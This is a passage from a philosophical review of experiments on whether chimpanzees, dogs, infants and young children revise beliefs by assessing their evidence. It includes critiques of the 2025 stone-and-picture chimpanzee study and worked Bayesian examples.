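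But the chimpanzee may only think "he can't see my hand there", which is a thought about what another individual sees, not about how well anything supports a belief. An opaque lid leaves the competitor without evidence, whereas an unreliable informant gives him evidence he would do better to ignore. These experiments are good evidence that apes understand something about what others can see, but they do not test whether an ape would lose confidence in its own belief on learning that its evidence was bad.

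### The Acquisition Problem

Niederl and Virányi's objection concerns how animals acquire their distrust. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An experimenter who wants to know how an animal responds to an unreliable source must first let the animal find out that the source is unreliable.
2. Nobody can tell the animal this, so it has to follow the source and be disappointed.
3. Each disappointment is an overriding defeater. The empty container shows that the food is not where the source indicated.
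4. A series of such disappointments can make an animal stop following the source even if it never thinks about the source's reliability.
5. The later test involves the same source, the same kind of evidence and the same reward, so the effect of the disappointments carries over.
6. The animal would therefore behave in the same way whether or not it judged the source to be unreliable.
7. So its behaviour gives us no reason to prefer the explanation that it did.

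The last step is an application of Fitzpatrick's principle about rival explanations.

The objection works well against the experiment with dogs. When a person repeatedly points a dog to an empty container, the dog's association between that person's pointing and food weakens, which psychologists call extinction. The dog may also come to dislike the person. It has no such history with a new person, so it follows the new person's pointing as usual. Extinction or dislike can therefore explain both the original result and the control.

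Niederl and Virányi apply the same objection to the lens test. They say a chimpanzee that picks the large-looking grape a few times and gets a small one could learn to avoid the large-looking grape when it is in a box. But this rule may be harder to learn than they suppose. Sarah Boysen's chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger dish of sweets although they lost it every time, and Melis and Monsó say that chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn to choose the smaller of two rewards to get the larger. Niederl and Virányi limit their rule to grapes in boxes, but this does not explain why the chimpanzees would find the larger-looking grape so much easier to resist. The lens test is therefore better evidence for Melis and Monsó's view than the experiment with dogs, although a chimpanzee that relied on memory could also have passed it.

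### Whether the objection proves too much

People often learn distrust in the same way, as Niederl and Virányi acknowledge. Someone usually discovers that Amy's weather forecasts are unreliable by believing several of them and getting wet. A person who learns this from experience can still have an opinion about Amy's forecasts.

The objection concerns what we can infer from behaviour, so it doesn't imply that. If we knew only that a woman had got wet three times and then ignored Amy's next forecast, we could not tell whether she had assessed Amy's reliability or had just stopped responding to her forecasts. We normally know more than this about people, because they can tell us why they ignored a forecast.

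Niederl and Virányi state their conclusion too broadly. They claim that if an animal learns that a source is unreliable through its own experience of related disappointments, nothing supports the view that it is responding to an undermining defeater. Suppose that Amy now tells the woman that the museum is closed on Mondays, and the woman checks. Everything the woman knows about Amy's reliability comes from her experience with the rain, but her checking is still some evidence that she has formed a view about Amy's word in general. Whether a test supports such a conclusion depends on how closely it resembles the earlier disappointments, not on whether she learned from them. Melis and Monsó's requirement of a new setting therefore partly answers the Acquisition Problem, but the experiments with dogs and lenses do not meet that requirement.

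Testing in a new setting would not rule out dislike. If the woman had come to dislike Amy, she might ignore whatever Amy said, and a dog might likewise avoid a person who has frustrated it. Experimenters could check for this by testing whether an animal avoids the person or only the person's information. Schmid and colleagues modelled their experiment on a study of 14-month-old infants that made such a comparison. The infants were less likely to crawl behind a barrier to see what an unreliable adult was looking at, but when the object was in plain view, they followed the unreliable adult's gaze as readily as a reliable adult's. The apes did not show this difference, but their test was not quite the same because the object was always hidden.

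### Learning from another animal's distrust

Niederl and Virányi suggest two kinds of experiment that would avoid the problem. One imitates a warning about Amy, which teaches you that she is unreliable without your ever having believed a bad forecast. An animal cannot understand such a warning, but it might watch another animal respond to an informant with suspicion. If it then hesitated the first time the informant gave it a tip, it could not be reacting to its own disappointments with that informant, because it would have had none.

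Niederl and Virányi think no simple rule could then explain the hesitation. But animals can pick up wariness from one another very quickly. In *Preliminary evidence for one-trial social learning of vervet monkey alarm calling*, Deshpande, Van Boekholt and Zuberbuhler showed wild vervets unfamiliar model animals, with or without other vervets' alarm calls. When the monkeys saw the models again without calls, those that had heard alarms the first time inspected them more for signs of danger. A monkey that saw others avoid an informant might similarly become wary of it as something unpleasant, not as a poor source of evidence, or might just copy the others.

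Such an experiment would therefore still need a change of setting. For instance, one animal could watch another reject an informant's tips about food. The experimenter could then test whether the observer rejected the informant's tips about something else while still approaching the informant as usual. This would be difficult to arrange, but it would rule out more rival explanations than either social learning or a new setting would alone.

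### A tunnel that hides the animal

The other proposal, which Niederl and Virányi consider more promising, does not involve unreliable sources. An animal must choose between two tunnels that lead to food, one transparent and one opaque. Normally it has no reason to prefer either, but if a competitor is watching, the opaque tunnel is better because it hides the animal. Niederl and Virányi call the competitor's presence a higher-order reason because it makes the tunnel's opacity a reason to choose that tunnel.

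The animal would learn three facts in separate phases:

- There is food at the end of the tunnels.
- One tunnel is opaque and the other transparent.
- The experimenter competes for food.

It would not encounter all three together until the test. If it preferred the opaque tunnel the first time it chose in front of the competitor, but not when unobserved, it could not have learned that preference from rewards in that situation.

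Such a result would be good evidence that the animal can combine separately learned facts, but it is less clear that the animal would have to consider its reasons. It could think "he is watching, he can't see into that tunnel, so I'll go that way", which is only about the competitor and the tunnel. One fact often affects the importance of another. A closed door matters to people only if they want to leave the room, and they can see this without thinking about reasons. If every such case involved a higher-order reason, far more animals would respond to higher-order reasons than Melis and Monsó suppose, and responding to them would no longer be a sign of reflection.

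The design also concerns reasons for action rather than belief. Niederl and Virányi reply that this makes no difference, because a higher-order reason is one that alters the force of another reason, whether that reason supports an action or a belief. But an animal might be good at choosing routes when someone is watching without ever considering whether its evidence supports its beliefs. Hurley allows for a similar difference between action and belief when she claims only that reasons for action do not require concepts.

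In February 2026, Niederl and Virányi listed an unpublished manuscript by Veit and Niederl, *There's a Reason to Hide Only When Being Watched*, as a full version of the experiment. It examines whether dogs respond to higher-order reasons, but Niederl and Virányi gave no results. In an equivalent experiment on belief, an animal would learn separately that a sign indicates food and that something else can produce the same sign. The experimenter would then test whether the animal combined these facts the first time it had to decide how far to trust the sign.

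## How chimpanzees revise beliefs when the evidence changes

Experimenters can change an animal's evidence within a single trial. They can give it two conflicting views of the same food, or let it discover what really made a noise it took as a sign of food. They don't have to mislead the animal repeatedly to teach it that a source is bad, so the Acquisition Problem is less serious for these experiments than for the ones with informants, though it still applies.

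### Two views that conflict

In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022) gave 18 great apes, 64 three-year-olds and 66 five-year-olds a choice between two boxes with windows in their sides. Each box held a reward, one bigger than the other. The participant looked through the windows and chose a box. The experimenter then turned both boxes by 90 degrees, so that the participant saw the rewards through different windows. On some trials the rewards looked the same as before, but on others, lenses made the one that had looked bigger look smaller. The participant could then choose again straight away or first peek into the boxes from above.

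Overall, participants peeked more often when the two views conflicted. The apes and five-year-olds seem to account for this, because the three-year-olds peeked slightly more often when the views agreed.

In a second experiment, 17 apes, 72 three-year-olds and 42 five-year-olds watched the experimenter put a reward into one of two boxes. A partner (another ape or another child) then looked into the boxes from the other side and chose one. On some trials, the other box already held an identical reward, and the experimenter secretly hid the first one in a hole in the floor of its box, so the partner chose the box that the participant believed to be empty. Children of both ages peeked more often after such a disagreement, but the apes apparently did not. Comparing the two experiments, the researchers found that apes distinguished conflict from agreement more clearly with the lenses, and three-year-olds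 more clearly with the partner. They concluded that human decision-making differs from other apes' mainly in being social.

But the apes may have ignored their partner because they had better evidence. The two views through the lenses were equally good, whereas in the second experiment the ape had seen the food go into a box, and the only evidence against this was its partner's choice. The researchers also tested participants when they did not know where the reward was but could see that their partner did. Children followed the partner about 90 per cent of the time, and apes 63 per cent. O'Madagain and colleagues use this result to show that the apes were paying attention to their partners. It also suggests that the apes treated a partner's choice as rather weak evidence, which would have given them little reason to doubt what they had seen.

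The researchers believe that the apes that peeked were examining the reasons for their beliefs. Another explanation, based on Leahy and Carey's work, is that the apes considered only one piece of evidence at a time and had forgotten their first view by the time they peeked. To test this, the researchers recorded which box each ape looked into first. The new evidence was the same whether or not it conflicted with the old, so apes that thought only about the new evidence should have started with the same box in both cases. But when the evidence conflicted, they were more likely to start with the box that the new evidence counted against. This is good evidence that they remembered what they had first believed. However, they could have followed a simple rule, such as "look first in the box that seemed best at first", without considering why it had seemed best.

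O'Madagain and colleagues also reject the suggestion that the conflict just made the apes hesitate and that hesitation triggered a search, because the apes looked in the boxes, where they could find exactly what they needed to know, rather than searching at random. Carruthers's account of curiosity can explain this too, since an ape that wonders which reward is bigger will look at the rewards. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* attributes more to apes, arguing that they can sometimes work out that missing information is the cause of their uncertainty, and that they can monitor and adjust their own beliefs. The results of the lens experiment can be explained without assuming this much, because a conflict can make an ape unsure without the ape realising that the conflict is the cause.

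The lens experiment also can't show whether apes judge some evidence better than other evidence. The two views were equally good, so the sensible response was to look again.

### Strong and weak clues

Schleihauf and colleagues published five experiments with chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda in *Science* in October 2025. In the first two, 15 chimpanzees looked for food in one of two boxes. Each chimpanzee received a clue pointing to one box and chose, then received a clue pointing to the other box and chose again. The researchers made one clue better than the other.

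In the first experiment, the weak clue was a rattle and the strong clue was seeing the food through a glass pane. In the second, the weak clue was traces of food behind a box and the strong clue was a rattle. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) reproduces the researchers' description, in which a piece of wood made the noise in the first experiment and a capsule of peanuts in the second. On some other trials, the chimpanzee received only one clue, made one choice and got whatever was in the box. The chimpanzee could not tell in advance whether its first choice would count, so it had a reason to choose carefully both times.

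The chimpanzees changed their choice more often when the weak clue came first than when the strong clue came first. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports this difference in both the first experiment (χ² = 14.03, p < .001) and the second (χ² = 20.52, p < .001). If the order of the clues had no effect, a difference at least this large would be expected in fewer than one in a thousand repetitions of either experiment.

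Press reports differ on how many chimpanzees took part and how often they chose rationally. Krywko writes that 20 chimpanzees took part in all five experiments, but the researchers' own figures are 15 for the first two and 22 for the last. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* gives a range of 15 to 23. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Krywko that the chimpanzees followed the evidence about 80 per cent of the time. Nautilus reports that they made the rational choice two or three times as often as the alternative, or between 67 and 75 per cent of the time. By either account, the chimpanzees usually, but not always, chose as a rational agent would.

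The researchers compared the chimpanzees' choices with those of a Bayesian model, which combines clues according to their strength. The order of the clues doesn't affect the model's final choice. A chimpanzee that always followed the newest clue would have switched in both orders, and one that stuck to its first choice would never have switched. The chimpanzees also can't have always trusted or always ignored noises, because the rattle was the weaker clue in one experiment and the stronger clue in the other.

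Even so, an animal could pass both tests by ranking the types of clue (the sight of food first, then rattles, then traces) and going to the box with the highest-ranking clue. It would need to remember the earlier clue, but it would not need an opinion about why seeing food is better evidence than hearing it.

### What a rational chimpanzee should conclude

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how clues of different strengths combine. Suppose a piece of food is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The chimpanzee then hears a rattle from A, which is three times as likely if the food is in A as if it is in B, so the rattle favours A by 3 to 1. A trail of food leads to B, which favours B by 2 to 1.

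We combine the clues by multiplying the odds. The odds on A start at 1 to 1, the rattle raises them to 3 to 1, and the trail lowers them to 3 to 2. The probability that the food is in A is now 3/5, so the chimpanzee should choose A.

If a stone comes out of A, the chimpanzee has another explanation for the rattle. The stone would have rattled wherever the food was, so the noise is no longer evidence for either box. The trail is the only evidence left, and the odds on A fall to 1 to 2. The chimpanzee should switch to B, although there is still a one in three chance that the food is in A.

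A repeated rattle should make no difference. If food made the first noise, the food will rattle again when the experimenter shakes the box again. If a stone made it, the stone will rattle again. The second rattle is equally likely in both cases, so it favours neither box. A chimpanzee that mistook it for fresh evidence would multiply by 3 again and reach odds of 9 to 2, or about 82 per cent. (If the first rattle was so faint that the chimpanzee may have imagined it, a second one does add something, because it confirms that there was a noise.)

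| What the chimpanzee has learned | Odds of A to B | Probability that the food is in A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| A rattles | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| A rattles and a trail leads to B | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| The same, and A rattles again | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| The same rattle and trail, and a leaf comes out of A | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| The same rattle and trail, and a stone comes out of A | 1 to 2 | 33% |

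The model describes which box a chimpanzee should choose, not how the chimpanzee decides. A chimpanzee's choices can fit the model without the chimpanzee doing any multiplication, just as a person can catch a ball without calculating its path.

### A third box and a second rattle

The third experiment used three boxes. As Krywko describes it, the chimpanzees heard a rattle from one box, saw food through a glass pane in another, and received no clue about the third. The experimenter then took away the box with the visible food. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box that had rattled over the one they knew nothing about.

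The chimpanzees evidently kept the weaker clue in mind after seeing the food. If seeing the food had replaced their earlier belief, they would have had no reason to prefer either of the remaining boxes. The Bayesian model predicts this preference, because removing one box does not change the relative probabilities of the other two. If the rattle makes its box three times as likely as the third box to contain the food, that ratio stays the same after the removal.

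But the experiment is odd, because a chimpanzee that has seen the only piece of food in a box, and then sees the experimenter remove that box, should think the food has probably gone. It still has a slight reason to choose the rattling box, since it may have been wrong about what it saw or there may be a second piece of food. It may also just find a box that makes a noise more attractive. A chimpanzee that ranked boxes by their best clue would also choose the rattling box.

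The fourth experiment compared repeated clues with new ones. In one condition, the experimenter shook the same box twice. In the other, according to ScienceAlert, the chimpanzees heard a second piece of food drop into the box. They were more likely to change their minds after a new clue than a repeated one. Krywko adds that hearing the same rattle again did not make them more likely to choose that box. This counts against the simple explanation that each noise makes a box a little more attractive, because two rattles would then attract a chimpanzee more than one.

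The result has other possible explanations, however. Animals often lose interest in a sound that keeps recurring, so the second rattle may have had little effect because it was familiar, not because the chimpanzees recognised it as redundant. The second piece of food was new evidence, but it may also have made the box more attractive. A chimpanzee that thought the box now held two pieces had a reason to prefer it even if it was no more confident that the box held any food. A new clue about the same piece of food would be a better comparison.

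Schleihauf and colleagues concluded that the chimpanzees explicitly represented and weighed the evidence. The third and fourth experiments suggest that chimpanzees remember several clues and what those clues were about. But a chimpanzee could remember a rattle without assessing how good a sign of food it is. The fifth experiment came closer to testing whether chimpanzees make that assessment.

### The stone and the picture

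Twenty-two chimpanzees took part in the fifth experiment. In the version with sounds, they heard a rattle from one box and, according to Krywko, saw a trail of peanuts leading to another. They chose the box that had rattled. The experimenter then took either a stone or a leaf out of it and let them choose again.

In the version with pictures, the chimpanzees chose a box because they had seen what looked like food in it through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed a screen. On some trials it had a picture of an apple glued to it, so the chimpanzees could work out that they had seen only a picture. On others the screen was clear, so they had no such reason to doubt what they had seen.

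The chimpanzees switched boxes more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen (χ² = 16.27, p < .001). The researchers found no sign that the effect differed between sounds and pictures. Engelmann told 404 Media that "no one really believed that they would do it".

The researchers take this as their best evidence that chimpanzees reflect. Hanna Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that to respond reflectively to a reason is to be "really aware why you hold certain beliefs", and that the chimpanzees showed this ability by changing their minds when the reason was defeated. Utrecht University's *Not only humans, but chimpanzees too are rational* quotes her as saying that they "understood that they had been misled". Put in steps, the argument seems to be this:

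1. The chimpanzee believed that there was food in the box because it heard the rattle.
2. The stone explains the rattle but does not show where the food is.
3. The chimpanzee switched after the stone and not, or less often, after the leaf, so it was responding to the fact that the stone explains the rattle.
4. To respond to this fact, the chimpanzee must have known that its belief depended on the rattle and understood that the rattle was no longer good evidence.
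5. So the chimpanzee reflected on its reason for belief.

The third step is fairly secure, because the leaf rules out the possibility that the chimpanzees were simply reacting to a new object. The two versions of the experiment also support each other, since a dislike of stones would not explain why chimpanzees switched after seeing a picture of an apple.

The fourth step is much less secure. When the chimpanzee heard the rattle, it may have thought "that thing in the box is food". When it saw the stone, it may have thought "that thing is a stone" and turned to the box with the peanuts. To do this it has to infer that the object it sees is the one it heard earlier, which is impressive. But all these thoughts are about an object in a box, not about a belief or about how well rattles indicate food. The same explanation could apply to the picture, which a chimpanzee could first take for an apple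 and then recognise as a picture.

Engelmann described the chimpanzee's reasoning to 404 Media in the first person, saying "I used to believe food was in there because I heard it" and then describing the discovery of the stone. This would be a metarepresentation, a thought about a belief. He said the reasoning takes him ten seconds to explain, even with language. But an explanation can be long because it mentions beliefs and reasons, and the chimpanzee may not have had to think about either.

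For Melis and Monsó, it would be enough for the chimpanzee to judge that the rattle was a misleading sign of food. The stone test fits this description better than it fits Engelmann's, because the chimpanzee has to connect the stone with the earlier noise. But it still might not judge the noise as evidence. Similarly, a person who hears footsteps, expects her husband and then sees her son doesn't have to consider how reliably footsteps indicate that her husband is there.

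### Undermined or overridden

Niederl and Virányi briefly suggest that their complaint about earlier experiments also applies to this one. They say the new evidence overrides the chimpanzees' earlier evidence instead of undermining it, since it makes the earlier clue irrelevant rather than merely casting doubt on it.

This version of the objection does not quite work. Making a clue irrelevant is one way of undermining it. In the calculation above, the rattle favours A by 3 to 1 without the stone and favours neither box with it, yet the stone is not evidence that A is empty. The stone therefore fits Niederl and Virányi's own definition of an undermining defeater, which is something that alters the standing of other evidence.

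The objection is stronger if the chimpanzees took the stone as evidence that A held no food, either because they assumed that each box holds only one thing or because they had stayed with a box containing a stone on earlier trials and found nothing to eat. The stone would then be an overriding defeater, and a chimpanzee could respond to it as it would to seeing an empty box. The chimpanzees' choices the first time they saw a stone come out of a box would help show whether they had learned this from the trials.

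We cannot tell which of these responses a chimpanzee had from the fact that it switched boxes. If the stone only undermines the rattle, the odds of A to B fall from 3:2 to 1:2, and the probability that the food is in A is 33 per cent. If the stone also counts against food in A by 4:1, the odds fall to 1:8 and the probability to 11 per cent. B is the better choice in both cases. It would be the better choice even if the stone made the chimpanzee only slightly doubtful about the rattle, since the rattle has to favour A by more than 2:1 to outweigh the trail.

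Both accounts predict that a chimpanzee will stay with A after seeing the leaf, because a leaf neither explains the rattle nor gives the chimpanzee much reason to think that the box is empty. The leaf therefore does not help to decide between the accounts.

### Comparing the box with one it knows nothing about

Combining the third and fifth experiments could separate the two accounts. A chimpanzee would hear a rattle from box A and see a stone come out of it. It would then choose between A and a box C about which it had received no clue, with no trail to either box.

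If the stone has only undermined the rattle as evidence, the chimpanzee should again have no preference between A and C. If the chimpanzee has concluded from the stone that A probably holds no food, it should prefer C. The predictions below use the same illustrative numbers as before.

| How the chimpanzee responds to the stone | Odds of A to C | Expected choice |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores the stone | 3 to 1 | A |
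| It stops relying on the rattle | 1 to 1 | No preference |
| It concludes that A probably has no food | 1 to 4 | C |

The experimenter would have to make sure that a stone was not evidence against food. Before the test, the chimpanzees could open boxes that were equally likely to contain food whether or not they held a stone. Otherwise a chimpanzee that avoided A might have sensibly taken the stone as evidence against food, and its choice would not show that it was unable to respond to an undermining defeater.

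A lack of preference is also hard to interpret by itself, because a chimpanzee that had lost track of the boxes would choose at random too. Confusion would be an unlikely explanation if the same animals preferred A to C when a leaf came out of A, preferred C to A when they had seen that A was empty, and were indifferent only after the stone.

Such a result would be good evidence that chimpanzees can respond to an undermining defeater as such, rather than as evidence that the food is elsewhere. It would not settle whether they reflect on their reasons, since Hofmann's view allows that a chimpanzee might simply stop expecting food in A once it had identified the thing that rattled. But it would rule out the explanation that Niederl and Virányi consider most likely to mislead researchers, that the chimpanzee only appears to respond to undermining and has actually learned that the food is not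 there.

A chimpanzee's willingness to trade would be another useful measure of its confidence, even when it had no other box to go to. Jones and Call's chimpanzees gave up a cup for half a grape when they were unsure what the cup held. An experimenter could offer a small, certain reward in exchange for box A before and after the stone appeared, and compare the chimpanzee's responses with its response to a box it knew nothing about.

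### A competitor's choice

*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, the 2026 conference abstract, describes four studies, but the first three match experiments in the *Science* paper. The first two are the experiments with strong and weak clues, and the third is the one with the stone and the picture. The abstract is useful for its sample sizes and statistics on these experiments, but it is not a replication of them. Only the fourth study is new, and Krywko reported in November 2025 that the researchers were still running it.

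In this study, 22 chimpanzees first chose a location, sometimes based on evidence and sometimes without any. A competitor then chose the opposite location, with or without evidence. The first chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had evidence, even if it could not see that evidence, and could then change its mind. Chimpanzees did so more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when the situation was reversed (z = 2.02, p = .043).

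This is weaker statistical evidence than the earlier experiments provide. If there were no real difference between the two situations, a result at least this large would still occur about four times in a hundred. The comparison also changes two things at once, because only the competitor has evidence in one situation and only the chimpanzee has it in the other. A chimpanzee that ignored the competitor's evidence might still change its mind more often when its first choice was a guess.

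A test of whether the competitor's evidence matters would compare trials in which the chimpanzee has no evidence of its own and only the competitor's evidence varies. Engelmann told Krywko that chimpanzees followed another chimpanzee's decision only when the other had better evidence, which is a stronger claim than the comparison in the abstract supports.

If chimpanzees do follow others only when the others are better informed, this fits the earlier experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues better than it first seems to. The apes in that experiment had seen for themselves where the food went, so they would be expected to ignore a partner who disagreed. The two studies would then be consistent, and together they would show that apes care what others choose mainly when they know little themselves.

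The competitor study also has an advantage over experiments with unreliable informants, because the chimpanzee can see directly whether the competitor has evidence. It does not have to follow the competitor to an empty box several times to learn whether the competitor's choice is worth following. However, the chimpanzee might think only "he saw something over there" and look for food in the same place. Experiments with opaque lids and screens already suggest that apes keep track of what others can see, and that ability may be all a chimpanzee needs to succeed in the new study.

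### Reactions and further tests

Scientists outside the research team have mostly welcomed the *Science* paper. In *Chimpanzees are natural scientists*, a commentary in the same issue, Hare (2025) holds that humans and chimpanzees share the potential to revise their beliefs rationally. *Chimpanzees can revise their beliefs*, by the Comparative Minds Research Group at the University of Girona, also accepts that the chimpanzees evaluated the evidence and compared its strength. Niederl and Virányi dispute that the chimpanzees thought about their own beliefs, but neither of these judgements depends on that.

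Hare and Engelmann disagree about how hard the task was. Hare told Scientific American that "it's obvious this is so easy for them", whereas Engelmann said that his team had expected the chimpanzees to fail the stone test because it was so complex. If the chimpanzees did find it easy, they may be very good at reflecting on evidence, or they may have found a simpler way to pass, such as keeping track of which object made the noise.

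Experiments with other species could help decide between these possibilities. According to 404 Media, Engelmann and his colleagues are repeating their work with capuchins, baboons, rhesus macaques, and human toddlers and older children, and similar tests might later be possible with crows or octopuses. ScienceAlert reports that the researchers think the ability may go back to a shared ancestor of the primates. But Engelmann does not expect monkeys to pass the fourth and fifth experiments.

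If the monkeys switched after strong clues but not after the stone, this would support his view that the stone test requires more than ranking clues. It would not show that the extra ability is reflection, because monkeys might also be worse at connecting the stone with a noise they heard earlier. The experimenters could check this first with a simpler test, such as whether a monkey that hears a rattle and then sees a stone stops searching the box for another object that could have made the sound. If a monkey connected the stone with the noise but still expected food because of the noise, that would be better evidence for a separate ability to judge whether the noise is a good reason to expect food.

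## When children begin to assess their own reasons

A chimpanzee that leaves a box after seeing a stone come out of it can never tell us why, but a child eventually can. Two-year-olds change their minds when they find a box empty, and children get much better at explaining themselves between about five and eight. During these years, researchers can compare how children use evidence with what they can say about it. Reflectivists tend to date rationality from the "age of reason", about six, when children can sensibly answer "why do you believe that?" Melis and Blakey think reflection may begin two or three years earlier, when children start to distrust bad informants.

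### Asking for help at 20 months

Infants who can hardly talk sometimes act as if they know they have forgotten something. Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, adapted a memory test for rhesus monkeys and gave it to 80 infants aged 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, and 3 to 12 seconds later the infant pointed to a box to get the toy. On some trials a curtain hid where the toy went, so the infant could only guess. Half the infants had learned during training that they could ask a parent for help instead of pointing.

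When they pointed, the infants who could ask for help chose the right box 66 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for those who could not ask. The two groups were right on about the same share of trials, but the infants who could ask gave fewer wrong answers. This suggests that they asked when they would otherwise have made a mistake. They also asked more often after longer delays and when the curtain had hidden the toy. However, 14 of the 40 infants never asked. They were right 56 per cent of the time, no better than the infants without the option, while those who asked were right 72 per cent of the time.

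Associative learning is a less plausible explanation for the infants' behavior than for the monkeys', because each infant had at most two trials at each level of difficulty and infants did not ask for help more often as the experiment went on. But Carruthers's explanation of opting out still applies. An infant who only weakly expects the toy to be in either box may prefer her parent's help to a guess, without thinking about her own memory. Even if she knows she is unsure, she may not know why.

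At about the same age, infants may keep track of what other people have had the chance to see. In *Can 18-Month-Olds Revise Attributed Beliefs?*, infants seemed to revise their view of what another person believed after working out that the person could have seen everything. Another possibility discussed in the paper is that they became confused and stopped attributing any belief. If they did revise their view, they used a fact about someone else's evidence, as apes seem to do with opaque lids and screens. They did not have to consider how good their own evidence was.

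### Trusting one speaker over another

In a 2004 study by Melissa Koenig and colleagues, children aged three and four listened to one adult name familiar objects correctly and another make mistakes, such as calling a shoe a ball. The adults then gave different names to an object the children did not know, such as a piece of woven bamboo. Melis and Blakey report that children of both ages identified the adult who had been wrong more often than expected by chance. Those who correctly said who had been right and who had been wrong accepted the reliable adult's name for the new object in 67 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

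Later studies found similar preferences when nobody asked the children which adult had been wrong, when the inaccurate adult was wrong only some of the time, and when a week had passed. The preference is therefore fairly robust, but it may have a simple cause. A child who hears someone call a shoe a ball may associate that person with things sounding wrong, and turn to the other adult the next time both name something. Melis and Blakey accept that these studies don't rule out this explanation, because the adults are still naming objects when the researchers test whether children trust them.

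Celeste Kidd and colleagues (2013) varied whether an experimenter kept a promise before testing how long children would wait for a treat. She promised children aged three to five something exciting, such as new crayons, and after two and a half minutes either brought it or failed to. She then gave each child a marshmallow and promised a second one if the child could wait about 15 minutes before eating the first. Children whose experimenter had kept her promise waited 12 minutes on average, compared with three minutes for the others.

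Psychologists have usually treated this test as a measure of self-control, but waiting only makes sense if the second marshmallow is likely to arrive. The children seem to have used what they had learned about promises of crayons to judge a promise of food. That is closer to distrusting a source than anything in the naming studies. However, each child met only one experimenter, so we cannot tell whether the disappointed children distrusted her promise, disliked her or had become impatient in general. Laura Michaelson and Yuko Munakata (2016) later had children watch the experimenter treat another adult well or badly, and the results were similar. These children had not been disappointed themselves, but they might still have disliked someone who behaved badly. A better comparison would give each child two experimenters, one who had kept her promises and one who had not.

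### An informant who is right half the time

Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, combined a change of setting with two informants. They tested 36 two-year-olds, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. Each watched people indicate one of two screens, then chose where to look for a reward (a toy for the children, food for the animals). One informant always indicated the correct screen. The other was correct half the time, so her actions gave no information about where the reward was.

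The informants first crouched behind a screen, in later trials lifted a container above it, and finally made a sound on one side. A child who had concluded that the second informant was unreliable should have been less willing to follow that informant the first time the informant used a new action, while still following the reliable one.

None of the three species did this. They followed both informants less as the actions changed, and the children's willingness to follow them fell the most. In further tasks that set the informants against each other, the participants chose the reliable one in almost exactly 50 per cent of trials. Only two children chose the reliable informant more than 80 per cent of the time, and three chose the unreliable one that often. Blakey and colleagues suggest that the participants may have concluded that both informants were unreliable, or may just have grown less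 sure what to do. If they concluded that both were unreliable, they were responding to an undermining defeater but applying it too widely. The results don't favour this explanation over the other.

The first part of the experiment also gave participants little reason to show distrust. With two screens and an informant who is right half of the time, a child finds the toy half of the time whether she follows the informant, does the opposite or guesses, so she loses nothing by following someone she thinks is unreliable. She could have peeked through a gap to check, but the researchers recorded peeking in only one trial with a child. When the two informants indicated different places, following the reliable one always led to the toy. The children's lack of preference in those trials is stronger evidence that they had not worked out whom to trust, although by then they had sat through more than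 40 trials.

Adults can fail this part too. Blakey, Melis and colleagues (2025) gave 120 adults a tablet version of the task in *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*. After a wrong choice, half saw a cross and then the reward in the place they had not chosen, while the other half found no reward. Adults in both groups followed the unreliable informant less often than the reliable one, in some cases after only two or three misleading trials. But when the informants competed, only the adults with the clearer feedback consistently preferred the reliable one.

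So a participant can notice that someone is unreliable and still not use this in a new task. The result partly excuses the toddlers, but not entirely, because they got better feedback than the adults did. The experimenters had tried to let the toddlers see the toy behind the other screen after a wrong choice.

Blakey, Dow and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective belief revision before the age of reason*, tested 93 children aged three to six with a reliable informant and one who was right half the time. Age and language ability predicted how strongly children favoured the reliable informant's indications, but not which informant they preferred when the two competed in a new context. The researchers conclude that a basic capacity for reflection may appear before age six and depend less on language than some philosophers have assumed.

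The first half of this conclusion is plausible, but the second is hard to infer from a study in which language ability predicted success. Better language might have helped children understand the game, or it might have helped them think of one informant as unreliable. The new context was meant to distinguish a judgement about the informant from a habit, and age and language made no difference there.

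### Being told that a reason is bad

Researchers can also tell a child that her evidence is poor, which they cannot do with a chimpanzee. She then doesn't have to learn this from repeated disappointments, so the Acquisition Problem does not arise. Hanna Schleihauf, who later led the chimpanzee experiments, used this approach with her colleagues in *How children revise their beliefs in light of reasons* (2022), which describes three studies of how children respond to reasons other people give them.

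In the first study, with 58 children in Germany, four- and five-year-olds distinguished good reasons from bad ones, but three-year-olds did not. In the second, with 131 children, four- and five-year-olds received evidence for one belief and then a reason for a different one, and they considered both when deciding whether to change their minds. In the third, 80 children of the same ages in the United States heard reasons to think that their own reason for a belief was good or bad. They were more likely to give up the belief when they learned that their reason was bad.

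The third study is the closest counterpart to the stone test and the best evidence that four-year-olds respond to undermining defeaters. It has a similar weakness, because a child might take "that was a bad reason" to mean "you are wrong" and look for another answer, thereby treating an undermining defeater as an overriding one. Adults sometimes make this mistake too, but a child who always made it would not have understood what was wrong with her evidence.

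Another experiment more strongly suggests that children assess evidence to some extent. In *Young children evaluate and follow others' arguments when forming and revising beliefs*, children aged four and five judged where an object was and then heard advice from someone who had a better or worse view of it. Sometimes the adviser added that she was certain because she had seen it. This made the children more willing to change their minds only if she had been able to see clearly. If they had been responding to her confidence, or to the word "because", the same words should have worked in both cases.

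By this age children can also compare someone else's evidence with their own. In *Children's developing ability to adjust their beliefs reasonably in light of disagreement*, Langenhoff, Engelmann and Srinivasan (2023) studied how children aged four to nine, and adults, responded to someone who disagreed with them. Depending on whose evidence is stronger, children may revise their belief or suspend judgement until they know more. Suspending judgement suggests that they don't treat every defeater as evidence for the opposite belief.

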